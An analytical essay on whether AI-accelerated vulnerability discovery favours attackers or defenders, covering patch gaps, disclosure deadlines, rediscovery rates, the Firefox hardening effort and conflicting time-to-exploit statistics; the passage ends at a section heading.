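# The patch gap argument: why faster bug discovery may not help defenders

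## The argument and the steps from finding a bug to being protected

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something the software should forbid, such as read another user's files or run commands on someone else's machine. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. The software's makers usually fix a flaw by releasing a patch, a correction to the code that everyone who runs the software then has to install. The patch gap is the time between the release of a patch and its installation on the systems that need it.

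The patch gap argument holds that defenders may lose ground to attackers when software flaws become easy to find, even if AI finds flaws equally well for both sides. Flaws did become easy to find in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in widely used software within about a month. Defenders can run such a search on their own code, but they must then fix each flaw and install the fix on every machine that matters, while an attacker needs only a flaw and an exploit.

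### The life of one flaw

In 2026 the security firm Calif used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to help find a critical flaw in PHP, an open-source programming language that runs many websites. Wiz, another security company, independently found the same flaw, along with a second one. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says the response took two months.

An AI tool's output is at first only a candidate finding, a possible vulnerability that no person has confirmed. Somebody then has to reproduce it. Anthropic or one of six outside security firms does this for most of the flaws that Anthropic's model finds in open-source projects. They also reassess how serious the flaw is, check whether a fix already exists and write a detailed report.

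The report goes privately to the people who can repair the software, either the vendor of a commercial product or the maintainers of an open-source project. Maintainers, who are often volunteers, look after the code and decide on its fixes. Coordinated disclosure means telling these people first, and the public only after there is a fix or a deadline has passed. The repair time is the time from the report to the release of a fix.

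*How to fix a bug in a fix* (Silvanovich, 2026) describes the steps that follow a bug report. Silvanovich deals with many vendors as a member of Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. The vendor validates the report and assigns it to a developer, who writes a patch for colleagues to review. Testers then check that the patch fixes the vulnerability and that the software still works, because a bad update can destroy data or leave a device unable to receive the next update. Some updates also need approval from a third party, such as a mobile carrier. A vendor can write the patch faster in an emergency, but testing and delivery usually determine how long the process takes.

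PHP's maintainers led the fixes, while Wiz, the network company Cloudflare and others prepared protections before the announcement. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (Zorz, 2026) describes the general procedure that OpenAI drew from the case. In it, testers use AI models to look for ways around the draft patch. The maintainers decide which distributors, hosting companies and security vendors to tell early, so that those groups can adapt the fix to older versions or write filters against attacks.

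Then the maker publishes the patch with an advisory, typically a CVE, which is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. According to Murphy and Stone's *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), the entry gives the affected versions, a short description and a severity rating, but usually no working exploit. Each organization that runs the software, they write, must then find out whether it uses an affected version, judge whether the flaw matters in its setup, test the update alongside its other systems and roll it out without stopping the business.

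Sometimes a fix has to pass through several companies before it reaches the user. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, had a simple fix, but makers of firewalls and industrial control systems had built the affected web servers into their products. Their customers had to wait weeks for new firmware, or never got it if the maker had gone out of business. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, calls this delay between companies the upstream gap. He points out that, for the user, the flaw isn't fixed until the update is on the device.

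### What a published fix gives away

Anyone can compare the code before and after a fix and work out what was wrong. In an open-source project, the change may be visible before most users can install the fix. A flaw that attackers exploit before a fix is publicly available is called a zero-day. Once the fix is out, the flaw is called an n-day. It is then publicly known, but it can still be exploited wherever the fix hasn't been installed.

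Murphy and Stone describe two early cases in which AI did the comparing. A security researcher asked GPT-4 to analyse the patches for a flaw in a remote-login library and got a working exploit. Either Murphy or Stone used Claude Sonnet 3.5, the published CVE descriptions and the projects' change histories to exploit several serious flaws within hours. Both models are long obsolete. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, November 2026) called zero time from patch to exploitation "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". A fix can also lead attackers to similar flaws. In 2025 Microsoft patched a flaw in SharePoint, its file-sharing product, and within days Chinese state attackers were using a similar flaw that the company had not yet patched.

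The usual disclosure deadlines are meant to press vendors to fix bugs while giving users time to install the fixes. The finder publishes the details 90 days after reporting the bug or, if the fix comes sooner, about 45 days after the fix. Some finders use different periods. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, in force until November 2026, a vendor that released a fix on day 47 could expect the details to be published on day 77.

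Disclosure deadlines are getting shorter. Project Zero publishes 90 days after the report regardless of when the fix arrives, and will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. The reduction is gradual because vendors objected that an immediate cut would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers. Project Zero has also dropped the extra time for installation, since withholding details protects nobody if attackers can work out the flaw from the patch. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets limits of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others from January 2027. Anthropic will still withhold full technical details after a patch, but for 30 days instead of 45.

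### The premises

Set out step by step, the argument is short:

1. AI speeds up the discovery of vulnerabilities for attackers and defenders alike.
2. AI also speeds up the making of exploits, including exploits for flaws that a fix has just revealed.
3. Repair and installation speed up much less, because they depend on people, on testing and on downtime.
4. More discovery therefore means more flaws that are publicly known and still open.

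The first two premises are fairly well supported. Statistics in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) show that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and people who accept it disagree about which step is slow. Murphy and Stone wrote in August 2025 that producing fixes was not the bottleneck. They cited Project Zero's figure that vendors had fixed 96.9% of the flaws it reported within the deadline, and blamed late installation. Nine months later Anthropic placed the bottleneck earlier, in verifying, disclosing and patching. Both may have been right at the time, since the flood of AI findings came in between. But the two delays carry different risks, because a flaw may still be secret until its fix is released, and the fix then shows attackers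 where the flaw is.

Murphy and Stone also give the strongest recent version of the argument, which they limit to "trailing-edge organizations", firms that rely on old software, understaff their security teams and install patches late. These firms have mostly escaped the consequences because attacks took skill, and there were far more vulnerable companies than skilled people willing to attack them. AI changes this because it can run much of an attack without supervision, guide an unskilled attacker through the rest and obscure the traces that investigators rely on. Exploits also appear sooner after disclosure, so a trailing-edge firm that caught up with today's best practice would still be too slow.

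Their fullest case is Equifax, the American credit agency. In March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a toolkit for web applications, announced a serious flaw in it. Equifax staff patched their systems within days but missed one old application, because the company relied on employees to remember what was running where. Attackers got in on 13 May and took records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax did not notice until 30 July. An audit years earlier had recommended automated patching and a proper inventory of systems.

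Murphy and Stone grant that AI could have kept that inventory. They also expect it to help with writing fixes and reviewing code, and eventually to give defenders a decisive advantage in spotting intruders on a network. But they argue that adopting these tools takes money and staff, and trailing-edge firms are short of both. They leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more at well-equipped firms. They draw on cases, surveys (only 32% of British businesses had a policy of applying updates within two weeks) and reasoning about attackers' costs. They make a good case that trailing-edge firms are exposed, but their evidence doesn't show how many more attacks to expect.

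### A worked example

The numbers here are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose that half of the systems still open install a fix every h days, and that attacks begin t days after the fix comes out (t is the time-to-exploit, counted from the release of the fix). The share of systems still open when attacks begin is 2^(-t/h). Adding up the open share over all later days gives the average open time after attacks begin, with zero days for every system that updated in time:

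W = (h / ln 2) × 2^(-t/h)

| h (days) | t (days) | Share open when attacks begin | W (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 50% | 21.6 |
| 30 | 4 | 91% | 39.5 |
| 15 | 4 | 83% | 18.0 |

When attackers cut their delay from 30 days to four, exposure nearly doubles. Installing patches twice as fast more than offsets this increase, even though 83% of systems are still vulnerable on the first day of attacks.

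Attackers can increase W only so far by moving faster. If they strike on the day of release, W is h/ln 2, or about 43 days for h = 30, so an attacker who already needs only four days has little to gain from more speed. Slower installation can increase W without limit. The formula is also optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that stragglers update at the same rate as everyone else, which was not true of the forgotten server at Equifax.

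### Is it worth finding the flaw at all?

W is a cost of publishing a fix. Whether the cost is worth bearing depends on what would have happened if the finder had kept quiet, a question that Eric Rescorla put to the Workshop on Economics and Information Security in 2004. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, compared two histories. If a well-meaning researcher finds the flaw first, attacks begin only at publication, and they cost C_pub. If a criminal finds it first, a period of secret use costs C_priv, and then someone notices, the fix comes out, and the public attacks follow as well. A researcher who stays silent risks the second history with probability p_r, the chance of rediscovery. Disclosure lowers the expected damage only if

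p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

Rescorla tried to estimate p_r from a public database. If researchers were using up a limited stock of flaws, discoveries in any one version of a program should become rarer as it ages. He looked at Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0 and found no clear decline. That would fit a stock so large that two people seldom find the same flaw, in which case publishing mostly gives attackers something they would never have had. Rescorla concluded only that the data could not show that finding and disclosing flaws was worth the effort. He added that faster patching would make disclosure look better and faster attacks would make it look worse. This is most of the patch gap argument, and he made it long before AI could speed up either patching or attacks.

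Rediscovery was the weak point in the argument from the start. On a mailing list that June, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that in his experience other people were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla replied that the question was open and understudied, and Ozment soon supplied data on it.

The test is easier to use in days. Let p be the chance that attackers would have found the flaw anyway, Z the number of days that systems would then stay open to secret use, and q the chance that someone attacks the flaw once it is public. Finding and publishing it helps if

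p × Z > q × W

This version leaves out the public attacks that follow a period of secret use, which hardly matters while p is small. With p = 1%, a full year of secret use (Z = 365) and W = 39.5 from the table, the left side is 3.65 days and the break-even q is about 9%. Publishing helps if attackers exploit a smaller share of published flaws than that. With the slower attackers in the first row of the table, the break-even q would be 17%, so faster exploits do weaken the case for disclosure. The result also depends heavily on how many published flaws attackers actually exploit.

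But p will not stay at 1%. If the first premise is right and AI speeds up discovery for both sides, attackers with similar tools will find many of the same flaws. At p = 5%, the break-even q rises to 46%. If p is above roughly 11%, publishing is better even if attackers use every flaw that becomes public. The equal discovery that is supposed to hurt defenders therefore also removes the reason for leaving flaws alone. Anthropic cites a rising rate of rediscovery as one reason for shorter deadlines.

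A partial answer is that a day of secret use probably does less harm than a day of public use, since, as Rescorla noted, only a few attackers know the secret. If it does a tenth of the harm, p = 10% brings break-even back to about 9%. Exploits that are easier to write may also raise q, and h may grow when the same few administrators have to install hundreds of fixes. What defenders gain by looking for bugs therefore depends heavily on how fast they install fixes, though none of this is a reason to stop looking.

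### A queue of flaws

The p, q test considers one flaw at a time, so it doesn't account for many flaws waiting for the same people to patch them. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models this as a queue. New flaws arise at random at an average rate γ. Defenders discover each flaw after a random delay, at rate δ, and patch flaws one at a time, in order of discovery, at rate μ. Patching has to outpace arrival, or the queue grows without end. The spare capacity, μ − γ, is the effective patching rate.

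Attackers meanwhile gather around each open flaw. Some arrive on their own. Each active attacker also draws in others at rate λ, and exploits the flaw and leaves at rate θ, so the crowd tends to grow at rate κ = λ − θ. The expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if

δ > κ and μ − γ > κ

Defenders must both discover and patch flaws faster than the crowd of attackers grows. An infinite expectation means that the few flaws that stay open unusually long attract so many attacks that the average per flaw has no limit, not that every flaw is attacked infinitely many times. In a second version, where attackers' interest fades with time, the average stays finite.

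In the paper's example, γ is 0.8, μ is 1, δ is 0.25 and κ is 0.15. Effective patching, at 0.20, is the weaker defence but still outpaces the crowd's growth, and a flaw suffers 34 exploits on average. Then AI doubles the defenders' two rates and the rates at which attackers arrive. Effective patching rises to 1.20, but discovery reaches only 0.50. The crowd now grows faster than that, at 0.55, so the expected number of exploits becomes infinite. Patching even faster would not help, because discovery is now the limit.

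Cosandal and colleagues double λ but hold θ fixed, which raises the crowd's growth rate almost fourfold, and the result depends a good deal on this choice. If θ doubled too, the growth rate would be 0.30, well below the rate of discovery, and the average would stay finite.

This result is also awkward for the patch gap argument, since the defenders in the example need to find flaws faster. It arises because the model has no patch gap. In the model, a patch closes the flaw immediately, and publishing it doesn't alert attackers. Faster discovery also never lengthens the line in the long run, because flaws can join it only as fast as they arise. That reasonably describes a steady state, but 2026 is far from one. Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in targets where it once found a few a year, and a line that is stable on average can still grow very long while years of old flaws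 pass through it.

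## The case that defenders gain, and the systems it leaves out

People who expect defenders to gain think this backlog of old flaws will only have to be cleared once. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) states this view most confidently. Since February, engineers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had been fixing old flaws that AI models had found. They concluded that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will be able to find them all.

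Mozilla argues that attackers had an advantage when only skilled people could find certain flaws, because an attacker could spend months looking for one while defenders had to cover all of the code. It says this advantage shrinks once machines can find the same flaws cheaply. Mozilla had also seen no flaw that an elite researcher couldn't have found. It doesn't expect future models to reveal entirely new kinds of flaws, because people designed Firefox in parts that they could reason about. It warns that this could change if AI writes code that people no longer understand.

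### Is the stock running down?

Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) gave the first good evidence that finding and fixing flaws can deplete the supply. Rescorla had found no clear decline in the rate of discovery, but his database didn't reliably record when a flaw had entered the code. Ozment and Schechter used the change history of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first. They dated by hand 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years, of which 87 were in the code from the start. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model of the intervals between reports, they estimated that 67.6% of the old flaws had been found, leaving about 42 still hidden. Progress was slow, with the first half of the reported old flaws taking at least 2.6 years to find.

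In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later studied 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox, up to 2020. Both became less vulnerable with age, although newer code wasn't necessarily safer.

Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were looking for flaws or how skilled they were, so a fall in reports may mean that few flaws remain, or only that the usual methods have found what they can. Later results at Firefox favour the second explanation. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month throughout 2025 and 423 in April 2026, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Some of the bugs fixed that spring were 15 or 20 years old. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* argues that slow tools had made flaws look rare everywhere. Fixing one flaw hardly matters if a program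 has 6,000 of them, though it would if the program had only six.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) allows a rough estimate of what share of the existing flaws one search found. A group of 45 AI agents looked for flaws in 15 open-source projects and shared what they learned on a forum. They found 266 flaws at a roughly constant rate, with no sign that they were running out of flaws to find. Other agents, each working alone on an assigned part of the projects' core code, found 21 flaws, 12 of which the group also found.

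About half of the forum group's finds, some 133, were in that same core code. Ecologists estimate the fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next, and the same sum works here. The forum group found 12 of the 21 flaws that the solo agents found, or 57%. If it found 57% of everything in the core code, the total there is

133 × 21 / 12 ≈ 233

and the two searches together found 142 of them. This is probably too low, because two searches with the same model will tend to find the same easy flaws. It also leaves out whatever the model can't find at all.

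Better search methods keep finding more flaws. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* describes how Yan Shoshitaishvili and his undergraduates at Arizona State University searched the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. With older GPT models they found about 300 flaws. Better workflows raised that to about 600, and training the models on the properties of known flaws raised it to about 1,000. The number of flaws may well be finite, but nobody knows how large it is. The article still predicts that discovery will peak once AI has worked through the backlog of old software, though it acknowledges that this may be misplaced optimism.

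### Would attackers have found the same flaws?

Removing a flaw hinders attackers only if they would otherwise have found and exploited it. Most flaws are never exploited. CyberScoop reports that attackers exploited 14 of 1,061 AI-found flaws in the first half of 2026. Two studies in 2017 examined how often two parties find the same flaw.

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined more than 200 secret flaws that a private research group had collected, and found that they stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown 'zero-day' flaws hang around a long time* (2017) reports that a quarter lasted less than 1.51 years and a quarter more than 9.5. One of RAND's researchers, in slides shown at Black Hat, a security conference, put the chance that somebody else would find a given flaw at 5.7% a year. If that rate held for the average lifetime,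 the total chance would be 1 − 0.943^6.9, or about a third.

In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris instead counted duplicates among more than 2,600 flaws reported to the makers of browsers, Android and OpenSSL. Of these flaws, 12.7% had been found independently by two or more parties. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the duplicates came within a month of the first report. The higher rates may occur because researchers who hunt for rewards often search the same popular products.

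AI seems to have raised these rates a good deal. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimates that "maybe a third of valid security bugs" in Samba, a file-sharing program he helps develop, are now reported more than once. In the same discussion, Greg KH (2026), a senior Linux kernel maintainer, said that different groups were reporting the same kernel flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Willison (2026) quotes another kernel developer, Willy Tarreau, as saying that he was seeing duplicates daily, which had never happened before.

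In the worked example, publishing is better once overlap exceeds about 11%, even if attackers use every published flaw, and a third is well above that. But this figure counts duplicates among people who report what they find, often using the same tools. Attackers may look elsewhere, so it is at best a rough guide to what they would find. Overlap also hurts defenders, because a flaw that several people have found is hard to keep secret while somebody repairs it. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, called AI-detected bugs "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware.

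### Searching before the attackers do

If attackers and defenders will find the same flaws, it matters who looks first. For this reason, Anthropic gave its partners Claude Mythos Preview before any public release. The best-documented result is from Firefox. Mozilla fixed 22 security flaws in Firefox 148 using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and 271 in Firefox 150 using Mythos Preview. It rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning that ordinary browsing, such as opening a web page, could trigger them.

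Mozilla had tried language models on its code before, but they raised too many false alarms. The new system runs many virtual machines and gives each a file to examine. The model assumes that the file contains a bug, writes and runs a test case to demonstrate it, and discards any suspected bug it can't reproduce. Mozilla built the system on its existing testing equipment and connected it to the process its engineers use to remove duplicates, judge severity and ship fixes.

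The company also planned to scan every change as developers add it. This is a better answer to the patch gap than faster repair, because users never have to patch a flaw that developers catch before release. But it does little for code that has already been released, which can remain in software for years. In Ozment and Schechter's study of OpenBSD, at least 61% of the code in the last version they examined was unchanged from the first, seven and a half years earlier.

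Firefox may also be a poor guide to other projects. Mozilla is well resourced compared with many open-source projects, as Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) notes. More than 100 people contributed code to the April effort. By November, security fixes took up 27% of Firefox's engineering effort, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had by then found 81 more flaws in the browser. Firefox's head, Ajit Varma, remains optimistic that his engineers can fix flaws before attackers use them.

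We can't tell from published counts whether the flow of bugs is slowing. Mozilla used to group the memory errors it found internally under a single CVE, but it now publishes an advisory for each (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*). A later release can therefore appear to have more bugs than an earlier one even when it doesn't.

The advantage of early access is also less exclusive than it seems. The Arizona State team used older GPT models with better workflows to exceed its benchmark of 479 Linux kernel flaws credited to Mythos. Patient attackers could do the same. Anthropic itself expected many companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview soon. A head start helps those who can find flaws, fix them and ship the fixes before it ends, as Mozilla did.

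### Letting AI write the fixes

If AI could also repair flaws, patching, the slow step in the patch gap argument, would speed up along with discovery. DARPA, the American defence research agency, tested whether AI could do this in its AI Cyber Challenge. Teams built systems to find and repair flaws without human help in real open-source programs, into which the organisers had planted flaws. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%, or about four in every five they found.

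Companies now use such tools on their own code. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning tool that also proposes fixes, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the speed partly to these firms repairing their own software without having to go through volunteer maintainers. OpenAI also sent Mozilla suggested fixes with its 81 findings, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

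None of these numbers measures how many of the fixes were correct. A patch can pass its tests and still be wrong, so writing patches faster moves work to the people who review them. The Arizona State team had a similar problem because, even with AI, it couldn't write reports with detailed research and a proposed fix as fast as it found flaws. Mozilla had free access to the best models from two companies, but its engineers still spent far more time on Firefox security than before.

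### Software that updates itself

Browsers and many phone apps install their own updates, and the operator of a cloud service can repair it for every customer at once. If half of the remaining browsers update every two days, the formula used earlier gives an average exposure of 2/ln 2, or 2.9 days, even if attacks begin on the day of the fix. The average is 43 days when half of the remaining systems update every 30 days. Mozilla has shortened its release cycle since September 2026 and keeps bug reports private until most users have the update.

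But keeping the report secret doesn't hide the fix. Antipov (2026) reports in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that Mozilla has seen signs that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, can turn a Firefox patch into an attack on older versions. Automatic updates limit the damage to those few days and to people who have turned updates off or whose machines are too old for the new version.

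Many organizations can't copy this practice for their servers. Bagnall says some of his colleagues seem to spend their whole careers planning upgrades of OpenStack, a system for running private clouds, while their own workstations update automatically. A failed server update can stop a business, whereas a failed workstation update inconveniences one person. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in November that the large number of flaws found by AI could cause more outages if companies handle them badly.

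### Protection that doesn't wait for a patch

Good design can make a flaw hard to use before anyone has fixed it. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a process with limited access to the rest of the computer. An attacker who takes over that process usually needs a second flaw to get out. Researchers had escaped the sandbox by altering prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects take their behaviour. Mozilla froze these templates by default instead of repairing each case. Its logs show that Mythos Preview tried this route many times in 2026 and failed, which is unusually direct evidence that such defences work against AI.

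The model did find other ways out of the sandbox. Several of the bugs that Mozilla made public are sandbox escapes, and one gets through a further barrier that Mozilla had built around third-party code. In these tests the model could assume that it already controlled the sandboxed process, so each escape is only part of an attack. Rewriting code in a memory-safe language such as Rust removes a common class of flaws in which a program reads or writes the wrong part of memory. Mozilla helped pioneer Rust, but says it can't stop everything to rewrite decades of C++ code and that Rust wouldn't prevent every kind of flaw.

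Organizations that only run software can add their own barriers. Anthropic recommends stricter default settings, a second proof of identity at login and full logs, since these help whether or not a particular patch arrives in time. A second login step stops a thief with a stolen password, but not an exploit that doesn't require logging in. Logs can show that an intruder is inside if somebody reads them, but trailing-edge firms are the least likely to have someone to do this because they are short of staff.

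### Systems that stay unpatched

wolfSSL is an open-source encryption library inside billions of devices. Mythos Preview found a flaw in it and built an exploit that forges certificates, the digital documents by which a device checks whom it is talking to. An attacker could have used it to put up a fake banking site that looked entirely genuine. The flaw now has a patch but, as with Heartbleed, the patch reaches a device only through new firmware from the device's maker. How far it gets depends on the device.

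A home router may have no automatic updates, and few owners think to look for new firmware. Once the maker ends support, it stops releasing firmware altogether. In May 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were taking over unsupported routers and selling access to other criminals, who could then hide behind the owners' internet connections. The FBI's main advice was to replace the router.

Hospitals usually can't change the software in an infusion pump or a patient monitor. The manufacturer has to show that the device is still safe for patients with the new software. American rules seldom require new approval for a security fix alone, but the testing still takes time, and staff have to take the device out of use to update it.

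Installing new firmware on the controllers that run a factory or a water plant may mean stopping the process, and an update that goes wrong can damage equipment or endanger people. Operators therefore wait for planned maintenance, which may be months away. Leaving a known flaw unpatched until then can be reasonable.

Old custom software has no vendor. The people who wrote it may have left, and the organization may not know what libraries it contains or, as at Equifax, that it is still running. Britain's National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that government departments had at least 228 legacy systems and that the government didn't know how vulnerable they were.

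AI could help defenders of some of these systems more than others. It could do most for custom software, if the owner still has the source code, because it could read the program, list its components and draft repairs. Even a perfect patch is useless for a router if no one supplies its firmware. Publishing the flaw then only helps attackers, unless the owner responds by disconnecting or replacing the device. Owners who can't patch a system can still isolate it, for example by keeping a controller off the internet and watching the traffic that reaches it. Some help is coming for defenders of industrial systems. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, reports on a programme with 11 firms that brings them Claude.

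### Two or three bad years?

People often reconcile the two sides by saying that attackers gain first and defenders later. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook*, published in July 2026, cites unnamed experts who expect attackers to automate two to three years before defenders see the benefit. In the long run, these experts expect AI to find and patch flaws by itself and to write code without security flaws. Anthropic also describes an "interim period" of fast discovery and slow patching, followed by much safer software, but doesn't say when that period will end.

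It is plausible that attackers would benefit first and defenders later. An attacker can adopt a new tool the day it appears and loses little if it fails, whereas a defender has to fit it into testing and approval processes. Defenders' gains also accumulate, because flaws removed from the code stay removed and scanning before release keeps some new ones out. The figure of two to three years is harder to justify, since Axios gives no calculation for it.

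The transition will probably take longer for some systems than for others. Mozilla said in April 2026 that it had "turned the corner", about ten weeks after it began. An industrial controller can stay in service for 15 or 20 years, so one installed in 2026 with today's flaws could still be running long after new software has become much safer.

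## How fast flaws are attacked and how slowly fixes are installed

Until that safer software arrives, defenders have to install each fix before attackers use the flaw. By one common measure, they are already too late. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, reports the mean time-to-exploit, which is the average time from the release of a fix to the first known attack. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the mean as 63 days in 2018, −1 in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes this to mean that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists.

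### What a negative average means

An attack that comes before the fix counts as a negative number of days, so zero-days can pull the mean below zero. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws, four of them 40 days before the fix and six of them 15 days after it. The mean is

(4 × (−40) + 6 × 15) / 10 = −7

These invented numbers match Mandiant's result, yet users have 15 days to install the fix for six of the ten flaws. The other four were attacked before a fix existed, so faster installation could not have stopped the first attacks on them. The mean would also fall if attackers kept a few zero-days secret for longer, even if they turned fixes into exploits no faster than before. The mean is therefore weak evidence for the patch gap argument, which is mainly about attacks after a fix is released.

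Installing a patch promptly still helps after a zero-day, because other attackers may follow. The three flaws that Mandiant saw attackers exploit most often in 2025 were all zero-days, in server software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. At least two groups exploited the SharePoint flaw before Microsoft released a patch, and three more did so afterwards. Time-to-exploit leaves out these later attacks because it records only the first.

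Most of the fall also came before attackers had much help from AI. By 2024 the mean had already dropped 64 days, and Kutscher writes that Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

### Why the clocks disagree

Other organizations measure different intervals. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) measures the time from a flaw's publication to its listing in a catalogue of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 in 2025, and the mean from 61.0 to 28.5. CISA lists a flaw only after learning of an attack, so the first attack may have come much earlier. The interval can also shrink because CISA works faster, even if attackers are no faster than before.

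*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) uses a larger catalogue from the security firm VulnCheck. Its median was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. These medians are much longer partly because the catalogue includes old flaws that attackers have only recently begun to use. Over the same period, the share of flaws that attackers exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% to 23.4%, close to the 23.6% that *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports for 2024.

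The most dramatic figures come from the Zero Day Clock, a website that several well-known security experts have endorsed. In March 2026 it showed time-to-exploit falling from 2.3 years to 1.6 days over eight years. Jericho, who works on a competing commercial database, writes in *Zero Day Clock* (2026) that he likes the project but thinks its chart mostly reflects skewed data. He found two definitions of time-to-exploit on the site, one ending with a confirmed attack and the other with the availability of an exploit. A working exploit may exist long before anyone uses it in an attack, and it may never be used.

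The starting date is also unreliable. Zero Day Clock's *Methodology* counts from the day a flaw appears in the US National Vulnerability Database, which is on average 15 days after the flaw is announced, according to Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps*. If an attack comes ten days after the announcement and the database entry takes 15, the Clock records −5 days and counts a zero-day, although defenders had ten days' warning. Jericho's database has 89 zero-days for 2024, whereas the Clock had 320.

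Even with perfect dates, the Clock's yearly comparison would exaggerate the fall. When the site last audited its figures, on 11 May 2026, a flaw published that year was at most a little over four months old. The 2026 figures therefore left out any flaw that attackers will first exploit a year or more after publication, while attackers had had eight years to exploit flaws from 2018. The mean for 2026, by then 2.4 days, came from only 44 flaws. The figures for the early years may also be too high, because few people systematically tracked attacks in 2018 and the first recorded attack may have come long after the real one.

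The comparison is fairer when every flaw gets the same amount of time. Garrity counted roughly 200 flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, similar to 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024. The 2026 count may rise as evidence of old attacks emerges, but so far it shows no sudden acceleration.

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
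|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher (Mandiant) | Release of the fix | First known attack | Mean 63 days (2018) | Mean −7 days (2025) |
| Rapid7 | Publication | Listing by CISA | Median 8.5 days (2024) | Median 5.0 days (2025) |
| Garrity (VulnCheck) | Publication | First evidence of an attack | Median 120 days (2025) | Median 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Zero Day Clock | Entry in the US database | First evidence of an attack | Mean 830 days (2018) | Mean 2.4 days (2026, to May) |

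### More attacks on flaws that have a fix

The number of n-days that attackers exploit matters more to the patch gap argument than any of these averages. The best evidence is the September study by Google Threat Intelligence Group, which covers January 2025 to August 2026. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, against 127 in all of 2025. Zero-days rose only from an average of 8 a month to 11.

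These averages give a rough estimate for n-days. In 2025 there were 10.6 exploited flaws a month, of which 8 were zero-days, leaving about 2.5 n-days. In 2026 there were 17.6 a month, of which 11 were zero-days, leaving nearly 7. The subtraction is valid because Google's chart, reproduced in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026), splits one monthly count into zero-days and n-days.

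The result is inferred from small, rounded numbers. Google Threat Intelligence Group elsewhere counted 90 zero-days for 2025, which would leave about 3 n-days a month instead of 2.5. With either figure, attacks on n-days at least doubled.

Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to compare versions of a program and turn patches into exploits. Some increase would be likely even if attackers worked no faster, because they had more published flaws to choose from. Zero-days also jumped to 22 in August. Excluding August, the monthly average for 2026 is a little over nine, hardly more than in 2025. If later months resemble August, installing patches faster will prevent a smaller share of first attacks.

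Google's count is rising while Garrity's is flat, but the two cover different attacks. VulnCheck added 495 exploited flaws to its catalogue in six months, more than three times Google's total for eight months. A third of VulnCheck's were in website management systems, many of them in WordPress plugins. In Google's smaller set, attacks on flaws that it rates as high risk rose from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026. Attacks on the most dangerous flaws may therefore have increased while quick attacks on flaws in general stayed level.

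### Most flaws are never attacked

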